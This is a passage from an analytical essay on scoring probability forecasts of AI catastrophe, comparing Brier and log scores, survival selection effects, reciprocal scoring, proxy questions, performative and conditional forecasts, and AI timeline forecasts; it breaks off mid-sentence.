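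It helps to think about the decisions people would make with the forecasts. Imagine a government that can pay a cost $c$ to avert a loss of 1, and pays whenever the forecast $p$ is higher than $c$. If the event doesn't happen, the government has wasted $c$ in every case where $c$ was below $p$. If the event does happen, it loses 1 when it could have paid $c$, in every case where $c$ was above $p$. Averaging these regrets over all costs from 0 to 1 gives

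$$\int_0^p c\,dc=\frac{p^2}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int_p^1(1-c)\,dc=\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}$$

which is half the Brier score. If each cost instead gets a weight of $1/(c(1-c))$, the same calculation gives exactly the log score. So the Brier score treats decisions at all costs as equally important, while the log score puts much more weight on precautions that are very cheap or very expensive compared with the loss. Many precautions against AI catastrophe are cheap compared with the loss, which is a good reason to prefer the log score for this subject.

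The main argument for the Brier score is that it limits how much a forecaster can lose on a single question. Under the log score, giving a probability of zero to an event that happens brings an infinite loss, which no later forecasts can offset. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, but this prevents forecasters from reporting a belief of 0.01%. Even within those limits, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if they are right and loses another 2.3 if they are wrong. That is appropriate if the official answer is correct, but if a question is resolved wrongly, a forecaster who gave 0.1% to the official answer loses 6.9, as much as from ten forecasts of 50%. Under the Brier score, they lose 1.0, as much as from four such forecasts.

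The log score seems the better default for comparing working models, because differences in log score are likelihood ratios and models can earn credit while an event still hasn't happened. The Brier score is easier to defend for a public tournament with loosely worded questions and occasional wrong resolutions. Reporting both takes little extra work, and if they rank two models differently, the grader should look first at the forecasts closest to 0% and 100%.

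## Scoring forecasts of rare or unresolvable catastrophes

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The experts' figure is about eight times as high, which could easily change what a government should do about AI. But if humanity survives to 2100, that outcome will provide almost no evidence about which group had the better forecast.

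### What a century without extinction would show

The superforecasters' figure implies a 99.62% chance of no extinction and the experts' figure implies 97%. If extinction doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio in the superforecasters' favour is therefore $0.9962/0.97\approx 1.027$. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would move from 50% to 50.7%. To reach odds of 20 to 1, they would need

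$$\frac{\ln 20}{\ln 1.027}\approx 112$$

independent non-events, all with the same pair of forecasts. There is only one twenty-first century to observe.

Grading the forecasts every year doesn't help, because the ratios for all the years up to 2100 multiply to the same 1.027. If both groups spread their risk evenly over that period, the four years since the tournament give a ratio of about 1.001.

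The Brier and log scores treat this pair of forecasts somewhat differently.

| | Brier | Log |
|---|---:|---:|
| Advantage of the 0.38% forecast if there is no extinction | 0.0009 | 0.027 |
| Advantage of the 3% forecast if there is extinction | 0.052 | 2.07 |
| Event frequency at which the two forecasts would tie | 1.7% | 1.3% |

For the last row, suppose one forecaster gives each of many separate events a 0.38% chance and another gives each a 3% chance. Under the Brier score, they tie if 1.7% of the events happen, which is halfway between the forecasts. Under the log score, they tie at 1.3%, so the higher forecast starts to score better at a lower event rate.

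The Brier and log scores differ more when one forecast is extremely low. Suppose one forecaster had put the probability of extinction at one in a million, another had put it at 0.38%, and extinction happened. Their Brier scores would be nearly the same, at 1.000 and 0.992, but their log scores would be 13.8 and 5.6. The log score is therefore much better at exposing overconfidence about extinction, but only after extinction has happened, when nobody would be left to calculate it.

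### Scores that nobody collects

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy only if the forecaster gets the score whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of catastrophe is $q$, and expects to be around to collect their score with probability $s$ if it happens. If it doesn't happen, they certainly collect. With the Brier score, their expected penalty for reporting $p$ is

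$$sq(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$$

and the report that minimises it is

$$p=\frac{sq}{sq+1-q}$$

The log score gives the same answer. For extinction, $s$ is zero, so the best report is 0% whatever the forecaster believes. A modest chance of collecting still leaves a large distortion. Someone who believes the risk is 3% and expects a 10% chance of collecting if it happens should report 0.31%. With a 12% chance, they should report about 0.38%, which is the superforecasters' median. The match is a coincidence and isn't evidence that the superforecasters shaded their answers, since the tournament didn't pay for its long-range forecasts this way. But reputation creates much the same incentive as a prize, because only survivors can think less of someone for a bad forecast.

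In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the opposite incentive. They argue that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report something near the top, because the log score's penalty for a mistaken 0% is infinite. They are more exact in a footnote, where the best report is the mean of the range. That is also the right number for a bet or a budget, as the second section showed. For extinction, nobody would ever suffer the infinite penalty, so in practice forecasters have an incentive to report lower probabilities.

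Survival also determines which outcomes anyone can see, because only survivors can grade an extinction forecast, and for them the answer is always "no". Of a thousand worlds like ours with a true extinction risk of 50% this century, about 500 would still have people in 2100 to grade the forecasts. They would all find that 0.38% scored better than 3%, and 3% better than 50%. If the true risk were one in a million, people would survive in nearly all of the thousand worlds and find the same thing.

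On one view, graders shouldn't count survival as evidence if they could not have observed anything else. The ratio of 1.027 then becomes 1. This makes little difference when comparing 0.38% with 3%, but it matters more for someone who had said 50%, because ordinary updating would count survival against them by a factor of 2. The selection effect is weaker for smaller catastrophes. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of potential graders, though they might lack the forecasting website, the prize money or the time to look up old predictions.

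### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers. The organiser puts skilled people into two teams that can't communicate, and each person's prize depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Because the prizes don't depend on the actual outcome, the organiser can pay them within days, even for a question about 2100.

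*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to explain why reciprocal scoring might produce honest forecasts. Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero without thinking, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer, so the prize alone doesn't favour careful work. But if they know that at least one of them will do the modelling regardless, and they believe that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, then only 500 million is stable. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* makes the same point by calling the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without communicating because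 each expects the others to choose it.

The belief that careful work leads to one answer does most of the work, and it's the one most open to doubt for AI extinction. In the formal model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight $\alpha$ and about the prize with weight $\pi$. Her best report is

$$f=\frac{\alpha\,E[\theta]+\pi\,E[\bar f]}{\alpha+\pi}$$

where $E[\theta]$ is her own best estimate and $E[\bar f]$ is what she expects the others to say on average. If she expects them to agree with her, the two are equal and she reports honestly. But if she believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, she should report 1.9%.

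Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. A random third could win $100 for a good Brier score, and another third for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the $100 winners were drawn at random, regardless of accuracy. Errors are relative to the control group's average, so a more negative number is better.

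| Group | Median error, best estimates | Median error, full distributions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |

Both kinds of prize improved accuracy. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring on best estimates, but significantly worse on full distributions ($p=0.03$), which are closer to what a forecast of a rare disaster requires. The superforecasters whose answers participants had to predict were also competing for prizes based on what actually happened, so they were probably trying to predict reality. No panel has that incentive when forecasting extinction in 2100. None of the questions was about a probability near 1%.

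Their other study used two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters, who spent two weeks in 2020 estimating how 13 policies, including two bundles, would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. Nobody can check most of those estimates, because the government didn't adopt the policies as described. But the forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, and the country recorded nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of that year. Seven of the 19 people who answered a survey afterwards said their forecasts had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, by only about 15% on average.

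Skilled people working separately can agree closely and still be badly wrong. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They would trust reciprocal scores only where those scores also reduce noise or bias, or help predict outcomes people can check.

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its tournament for questions that would resolve after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts. Superforecasters earned better reciprocal scores than experts, and within both groups the people with better scores tended to give lower risks of extinction. This is weak evidence for the low estimates, because knowing a community well would produce the same result without any insight into AI. The superforecasters'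 advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had been discussing forecasts with each other for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts.

The method may also work less well with each use. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's published medians give future participants an obvious number to converge on. Someone paid to guess what other superforecasters will say about extinction could start from 0.38%, adjust it slightly for recent news and expect to do well. The estimates would then become more similar over time even if nobody had learned anything.

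### Near-term proxy questions

A grader can score events that should happen on the way to a catastrophe instead of the catastrophe itself. A good proxy can be far more informative. Suppose both the superforecasters and the experts thought that a serious but survivable AI accident was 20 times as likely as extinction. The superforecasters would then give it a probability of 7.6%, and the experts 60%. If the century passed without such an accident, the likelihood ratio in the superforecasters' favour would be $0.924/0.40\approx 2.3$, compared with 1.027 for a century without extinction. If there were an accident, the ratio in the experts' favour would be 7.9, and the forecasts could still be scored because people would have survived.

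The difficulty is that nobody has measured the factor of 20. A sceptic might think survivable accidents are very likely but extinction is nearly impossible, because people would take more care after each accident. The sceptic's forecast of accidents could then match the experts' even though they disagreed sharply about extinction.

Karger and colleagues propose a way to find good proxies before they resolve. Forecasters build a tree in which each early event leads to a later one, and other forecasters estimate the later event's probability on each branch. For an early event $A$ and a later event $X$, the "evidence ratio" is essentially

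$$\frac{\big|\text{mean of }P(X\mid A)-\text{mean of }P(X\mid \text{not }A)\big|}{\text{average spread among forecasters on the two branches}}$$

with a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In their illustration, AI doing well on a coding benchmark by 2030 raises the chance of annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045 from 10% to 45%. If forecasters' estimates had a standard deviation of 10 points on one branch and 5 on the other, the ratio would be $0.35/0.075\approx 4.7$. The Boston Red Sox winning the World Series makes no difference to growth, so its ratio is zero.

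A high evidence ratio shows that forecasters agree the early event matters. They may all be wrong, and the coding result can't show whether they are. We can use it to score the probability people gave to that result, but the 45% stays unscored until 2045. The ratio also ignores how likely the early event is. As Karger and colleagues note, a nuclear attack on Tokyo would tell us a lot about the risk of extinction by nuclear war, but it is so improbable that a question about small naval clashes may be more useful. The adversarial collaboration described earlier gives reason for only modest hopes, because its best shared crux was expected to narrow the disagreement by only about one percentage point.

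### Checking that forecasts fit together

Forecasters can find some errors before the outcome is known. Extinction by 2050, for instance, can't be more likely than extinction by 2100. A constant 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe adds up to about 7.5% over 78 years, so someone who gives 0.1% for next year and 3% for the period to 2100 must expect the yearly risk to fall. That may be reasonable, but they should be able to explain why.

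A more revealing check compares conditional forecasts with unconditional ones. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely extinction would be by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster said 1%. Their median forecast of extinction from AI, without that condition, had been 0.225%. Someone who held both beliefs could give AGI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070, because any higher chance multiplied by 1% would exceed 0.225%. For experts, the figures were 6% and 2%, which allow a chance of at most 33%. Anyone who accepts the superforecasters' conditional estimate but expects AGI well before 2070 should put extinction closer to 1%.

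This doesn't prove that any superforecaster was inconsistent. The medians may come from different people, and the survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament did. To find inconsistencies, a grader has to apply the check to each person's own answers.

Karger and colleagues think consistency checks are especially valuable for probabilities close to zero, where even careful people give erratic answers. A common error is to give a war in the next three years a lower probability than one's estimates for the separate years imply. But they propose the checks without testing whether people who pass them forecast better. People can also pass with almost any estimate of the risk, since giving 0.001% to every branch of a tree is as consistent as giving 99%.

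### Asking for odds

People find it hard to tell very small percentages apart. The difference between 0.1% and 0.01% looks tiny on a scale from 0 to 100, and a form that accepts only whole percentages can't record either number. Asking for odds makes the difference obvious, because the answers become "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 10,000".

The format of a question can also change the answer greatly. In the tournament's surveys of the general public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds. The two versions also showed people different example probabilities, so the odds format may not explain the whole difference. The public's two estimates differed by a factor of 750,000, while those of the superforecasters and AI experts differed by a factor of 8. There is no outcome to show which version produced the more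 accurate estimate. The public's answers probably didn't reflect a settled belief with either version.

Experts may be steadier, but we shouldn't assume they are immune. Karger and colleagues cite decades of research showing that people give too much weight to a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it and otherwise ignore it. They suggest letting people practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where events happen often enough to provide feedback. They also suggest reversing the usual question, for example by asking how many deaths from some cause would have only a 1% chance of happening. These methods might make answers more stable, but a person's answers can be stable and still wrong by a factor of a hundred.

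### Rules weighted towards low probabilities

The Brier score treats precautions of every cost as equally important, as the previous section showed, but a grader who cares about rare disasters can weight them differently. For any positive weight function $w$, the rule with penalties

$$\int_p^1(1-c)\,w(c)\,dc\quad\text{if the event happens,}\qquad\int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc\quad\text{if it doesn't}$$

is also proper. The weights determine which errors cost the most.

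In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model to forecast news events, rewarding each copy with a different proper scoring rule. They trained on 7,076 questions and tested on 965 others, of which 28.5% resolved yes. One of the five rules, Beta(2,8), puts more weight on low probabilities, while Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 50%. Lower is better in both columns.

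| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

In theory, the same report scores best under every rule, but the copies differed noticeably in calibration after the same number of training steps. The small differences in Brier score are less reliable. The results above use five forecasts per question, and with only one, the Beta(2,8) copy had the best Brier score, log score and calibration error. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds, the log reward did slightly better even on the Brier score. They ran the other rules only once.

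The experiment offers little guidance about extinction. More than a quarter of its events happened, and Turtel and colleagues cut off all forecasts at 0.1%. The weighted rule itself also has a property that matters here. Its weight function is

$$w(c)=72\,c\,(1-c)^7$$

which peaks at 12.5% and falls to zero as $c$ approaches zero. Below about 1.6%, it gives less weight than the Brier score does. For forecasts of 0.38% and 3%, the event frequency at which they tie is 2.0%, compared with 1.7% under the Brier score and 1.3% under the log score. Someone who wants to penalise underestimates of extinction should therefore prefer the log score.

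A more drastic proposal is to use an improper rule that punishes underestimates of catastrophe more than overestimates, because underestimates could lead to more deaths. Karger and colleagues oppose this. They would give policymakers unbiased forecasts and let them apply their own view of the stakes. That seems right, because a policymaker who knew that forecasters had inflated their numbers would have to guess by how much. However a grader chooses the weights, the best forecast of extinction under a proper rule is still zero if nobody collects on their score afterward.

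### The forecaster's dilemma

Disasters get far more attention than quiet years, so people tend to judge forecasters by whether they predicted the last disaster. Suppose 5 out of 100 possible disasters happen. One forecaster had given each of the 100 a 90% chance, and another had given each a 5% chance.

| | Always says 90% | Always says 5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Brier score on the 5 disasters | 0.01 | 0.90 |
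| Brier score on all 100 questions | 0.77 | 0.05 |

Someone who always predicts disaster looks excellent if people judge forecasts only on the disasters that happened. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but applying it only after a disaster reduces it to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of disaster. The best report is then 100%, whatever the forecaster believes. Forecasters who know that people will judge them this way have to choose between reporting what they believe and looking good afterwards.

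Extinction creates the opposite bias, favouring people who never predict disaster, because graders can only look at cases where it didn't happen. Scores for forecasts of smaller AI disasters can be biased in either direction. A journalist who interviews whoever predicted last month's cyberattack favours people who predict attacks every month, while a conference that laughs at old predictions of doom favours people who never make them.

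The remedy is to fix the list of questions before anyone knows the answers, and then score all of them. Someone mainly interested in severe events can still emphasise them. When scoring a forecast of how many people AI accidents will kill, for example, they can put extra weight on the probability of more than a million deaths, as long as they apply that weight whether or not more than a million people die. The score stays proper because the weight depends on the threshold, not the outcome.

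### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments owe the public an explanation when they impose burdens, for example by restricting the release of open AI models. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's record. They argue that all three fail for extinction from AI, though they don't object to people forecasting it as research.

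AI catastrophe has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to estimate its probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers, and using a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

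They accept that this is a matter of degree, and parts of a model of AI risk do have reference classes. For the relevant steps, a forecaster can use records of how quickly firms adopt new technology and how often safety procedures fail. But there is much less evidence about the step from a misbehaving AI to the loss of all human control, where the experts in Froolow's survey differed most from everyone else. So the premise seems right about that step, which matters most, but too strong about the rest.

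Forecasts of AI catastrophe lack a tested theory like the one behind asteroid forecasts. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind brain-based estimates such as Bio Anchors much weaker than those behind the asteroid estimates. The brain-based estimates also don't address loss of control.

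A defender could answer that the asteroid model also began as guesses, and that people can test a model of AI risk piece by piece. This is a fair defence of building such models, but it doesn't show that any existing one is good enough to justify a law. The factor of 20 between accidents and extinction is invented, and AI researchers can't estimate it the way asteroid researchers can estimate similar quantities.

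Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't establish skill at forecasting rare events, because a forecaster can do well on ordinary events and still greatly overestimate rare ones without anyone noticing. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a grader would need about a hundred million forecasts from each for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

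These numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events, so most of the gap between their scores comes from luck. If they forecast the same events, they get identical scores on every question with a probability above 1%, and the luck on those questions cancels. With G's floor written as $\varepsilon$, F's average advantage in log score is then about $\varepsilon^2/4$ per question, and the variance of the difference is also about $\varepsilon^2/4$. The number of questions needed is roughly

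$$N\approx 1.645^2\times\frac{\varepsilon^2/4}{(\varepsilon^2/4)^2}\approx\frac{10.8}{\varepsilon^2}\approx 108{,}000$$

The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 81,000. If the grader used only questions with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand would be enough under either rule.

*The forecasting proficiency test*, from Telling the Future, reports that it takes around 100 questions to separate skill from luck on ordinary events, and that the original Good Judgment Project took nine months to collect that many. But insurers and engineers deal with thousands of rare events, so their skill at estimating small probabilities can be measured. With enough cases, we can even test whether a probability is 1% or one in a million. About 300 independent non-events would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, and a single event would favour the higher one by 10,000 to 1. We can't observe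 hundreds of independent chances of extinction from AI, so the difficulty of scoring forecasts of it comes largely from the lack of a reference class.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a position about political legitimacy, and it gives no reason to think the true risk is lower than the estimates. The estimates could also be too low, in part because forecasters who understate the risk of extinction would never receive the bad score if it happened.

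One reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would increase the risk. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. Another reader thought forecasting AI risk was even harder than the essay suggests, because a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which requires a forecast of what would happen without it. For an asteroid, that forecast assumes nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no such baseline because companies would work on making their systems controllable even without the policy, in order to sell them.

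Karger and colleagues offer a different reply to people who would rather prepare for shocks in general than estimate the chance of each one. Preparation is expensive, so a government has to decide what to prepare for first, and that decision implies a probability even if nobody writes it down. A government that spends nothing on AI risk has also made an implicit estimate, which is harder for the public to examine than a published figure such as 3%.

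How much the unreliability matters depends on the policy. A precaution that would certainly prevent extinction is worth buying whenever the risk is greater than the precaution's cost as a share of the loss. If it costs 0.1% of the loss, it is worth buying whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%, and the government doesn't need to know which group was right. If it costs 1%, the decision depends on which group the government believes, and nobody has a scoring rule that could settle the question in time. The range of costs for which the decision is clear shrinks further if the government takes the tournament's lowest estimates seriously. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower than 12%, which a quarter of the AI experts met or exceeded.

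## Forecasts that depend on what people decide to do

The proofs that the Brier and log scores are proper assume that a forecast does not affect the outcome, as is true of weather forecasts. But a government that believes a forecast of an AI disaster may act on it and make the disaster less likely.

A forecast can be conditional on a policy without affecting whether anyone adopts the policy. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give the example of the UN's climate panel, which forecasts temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. Other forecasts, which they call performative, change the outcome because people believe them. A forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers onto other roads, and a forecast that powerful AI is close could attract the investment that brings it closer. A successful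 warning also changes the outcome, but the person giving it hopes it will turn out to be false.

### A warning that works

Suppose a company plans to release an AI system, and a forecaster correctly believes there is a 30% chance of someone using it to cause a disaster. The government can require safeguards that would cut the risk to 5%, and it will do so if the published forecast is 10% or more. She publishes 30%, the government acts and no disaster happens. Her Brier score is 0.09, while a rival who said 5% gets a better score of 0.0025. Yet if the government had relied on the rival's forecast, it would have done nothing and the risk would have stayed at 30%.

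Any forecast of 10% or more triggers the safeguards, which bring the risk down to 5%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 30%. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast correct if it equals the probability that results from publishing it, so no single number could have been correct here. Reporting exactly 10% would give the lowest expected Brier penalty, 0.05, compared with 0.11 for reporting 30%.

She can avoid the problem by publishing two numbers, 30% without the safeguards and 5% with them. Once the government has acted, the grader should score the 5%, because the 30% was about a situation that never arose. But this leaves the 30% untested, and she would have got the same score if she had said 60%. To find out which was closer, someone would have to look at similar releases without the safeguards, if there were any.

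Even two numbers are enough only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the government's decision. In symbols, with $Y$ for the outcome, $A$ for the action and $\mathrm{do}(F)$ for publishing forecast $F$,

$$P(Y\mid A,\mathrm{do}(F))=P(Y\mid A)$$

Boeken and colleagues prove that when we know only which things can affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if this condition holds. Suppose the warning also leads the company to test more carefully. The risk without government safeguards might then be 20% instead of 30%, so the forecast would also have to specify how much testing the company does.

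### Scoring only the action that people chose

A conditional forecast is observationally correct if its probabilities are right for every action people might still take after seeing it. It is counterfactually correct if its probabilities are right for every action they certainly won't take. Outcomes can only reveal errors about actions people might take, and a forecaster can exploit this.

Suppose a government will fund whichever of two safety programmes has the higher forecast of success. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second has 25%, probabilities taken from an example in Boeken and colleagues. A forecaster who reports these chances honestly gets the first programme funded and expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. If she instead reports 20% for the first and 25% for the second, the government funds the second, which halves its chance of success, and her expected penalty falls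 to about 0.19. Her record looks good because her forecast for the funded programme is correct and nobody tests her false forecast for the other one.

This works because even an honest forecaster expects a Brier penalty of $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the true probability. Normally she can't change that penalty, but here she can lower it by steering the government towards the programme whose result is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues adapted the example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes the version for decision markets, in which people bet on the results of different options and the prices determine which option gets chosen. A fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by getting a worse option chosen.

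With a stranger decision rule, a forecaster can have reason to be dishonest even about the chosen action. Suppose the government funds the second programme only if the forecast for the first is at most 40% and the forecast for the second is at least 40%. Reporting 40% for both gives an expected penalty of 0.21, which is still lower than the penalty for honest forecasts, although both numbers are wrong. Boeken and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that no ordinary scoring rule of any practical interest works for every way people might respond to forecasts. An ordinary proper rule remains proper if the forecast doesn't influence which action people take. Even then, it gives forecasters no reason to be honest about actions that have no chance of being chosen.

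One way to restore good incentives is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. In the funding example, she would then want the government to choose the first programme. But she would earn as much by reporting 90% and 10% as by reporting 50% and 25%, since only the order of the two numbers affects the choice. Adding a Brier reward makes her report the true 50% for the chosen programme, provided the reward is too small to make her prefer a worse decision. She still has no reason to be exact about the other programme.

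### What randomising would fix

If every action has some chance of being chosen, a forecaster who lies about one of them risks being caught. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) and other work on decision markets therefore combine random choice with a scoring rule that divides each penalty by the probability of the action taken. The penalty for an action that had a 10% chance, for example, is multiplied by ten. Averaged over the possible choices, the probabilities cancel and every action contributes equally, however the forecaster influences the decision. In terms of payoffs, according to *Securities Based Decision Markets*, she might as well be taking part in a separate market for each action.

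The table gives expected Brier penalties for the two reports in the funding example.

| How the government chooses and scores | Honest report | False 20% for the first programme |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always funds the higher forecast | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Funds the lower forecast 10% of the time | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Same, with penalties divided by the chance of the choice | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Randomising alone isn't enough, because the lie still lowers the forecaster's penalty in the second row. To remove that advantage, the grader must also reweight the penalties, which requires knowing the probability of each choice.

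*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the method sometimes requires the decision-maker to take an option with a worse forecast. A government might accept that when deciding which of several hundred AI systems to inspect, but it won't allow a release with a 30% risk of disaster to check a forecaster's honesty. Making such choices very rare doesn't help much, because the penalty for a forecast about an action with a 1% chance of being chosen is multiplied by 100, and one unlucky result could then outweigh years of other forecasts.

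### "As fast as is technically feasible"

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) made the AI Futures Project's forecasts "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of the Automated Coder by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The May 2028 date came from the simple uplift formula, which was only one input to Kokotajlo's overall forecast.

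The group had previously been unclear about whether it was forecasting what would actually happen. Its supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming there wouldn't be any. The group settled on assuming no such slowdowns because they thought this was more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. This is a good reason, because someone deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen otherwise, and a date that already allows for a slowdown doesn't provide that. The change can't fix the older forecasts, though. If two forecasters meant different things by the same date, a grader can't apply the new condition to both after the fact.

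The objection is that the condition makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. If the Automated Coder hasn't arrived by 2030, Kokotajlo could point to any pause in the previous four years and say that the condition had failed. Read literally, the condition may never have held, since companies always spend some time on safety tests and some computing power on customers. The group's example of a slowdown was government intervention, so it is unclear whether a company's voluntary pause counts.

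That question came up two days after the date on the group's post, when OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It paused more training in September, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. So AI companies weren't going as fast as they could, and on a strict reading the condition has failed.

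On a looser reading, the assumption held at least through November. The AI blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released new models by then. Holding back a release also matters less than pausing training, because the Automated Coder is defined by what AI can do inside a leading company, and a company can use a model internally without selling it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Its new forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which a two-week pause would probably not violate, though a grader would still need a figure for "substantial".

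In the November forecasts, everyone expected that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would let a company replace even the best human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027. In the same post, the forecasters called for an industry-wide pause. If companies do pause and no such system arrives in 2027, counting that as an error would penalise the forecasters for being persuasive.

### Which misses still count

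Some forecasts can still be scored when their condition fails. Suppose a grader can establish that deliberate slowdowns delayed the Automated Coder by at most three months in total. If it still hasn't arrived by the end of July 2030, it wouldn't have arrived by the end of April at full speed. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to it not arriving by then, so his log score is 2.3. If it arrives in January 2028, it would have arrived between October 2027 and January 2028 at full speed. The grader then can't tell whether it would have arrived by his November 2027 median, but can tell that it would have arrived by the end of April 2030.

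Slowdowns also can't explain why progress was faster than forecast. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland and colleagues infer a speedup of 1.7 times from METR's estimate. If that figure is right, AI reached it despite the pauses, and the log penalty is at least 3.2. But METR considered any total speedup from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, so a careful grader might wait for better measurements.

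The same reasoning applies to claims that progress has been slower than forecast. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 implied. OpenAI's pauses fell within that period, but if task length doubles every four months, a complete two-week standstill would reduce four months' growth only from a factor of 2 to about 1.8. A large shortfall would need another explanation, such as a difference in what the two measures cover.

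### What to write down in advance

To score a conditional forecast, we need a way to check whether its condition held that doesn't depend on whether the forecast came true. For example, the condition could count as failed if safety or legal reasons lead any of the three companies with the most computing power to leave more than a quarter of its planned training undone for 60 days in a year. The numbers are arbitrary, but anyone can apply this test without knowing whether the Automated Coder has arrived.

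Progress measures alone can't provide this test. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models has changed over time and suggested using it to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure means progress. If it stopped falling, the company might have slowed down deliberately, which would break the condition, or hit a technical obstacle, which would count against the forecast. To tell which, someone has to see the company's training plans and the reasons for changing them. That person shouldn't be one of the forecasters, and preferably not an employee of the company. Zvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to allow some form of embedded outside evaluators, who might be able to do this.

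The forecast must also say what happens to the score if the condition fails. The simplest rule is to cancel the question, but this can reward the wrong number. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, with a 90% chance of the Automated Coder by a given date at full speed, or on a slow path, with a 10% chance. The correct full-speed forecast is 50%. Now suppose alarming progress leads companies to pause on 60% of the fast paths and none of the slow ones, always before the milestone. Among the cases without a pause, the Automated Coder arrives on time only

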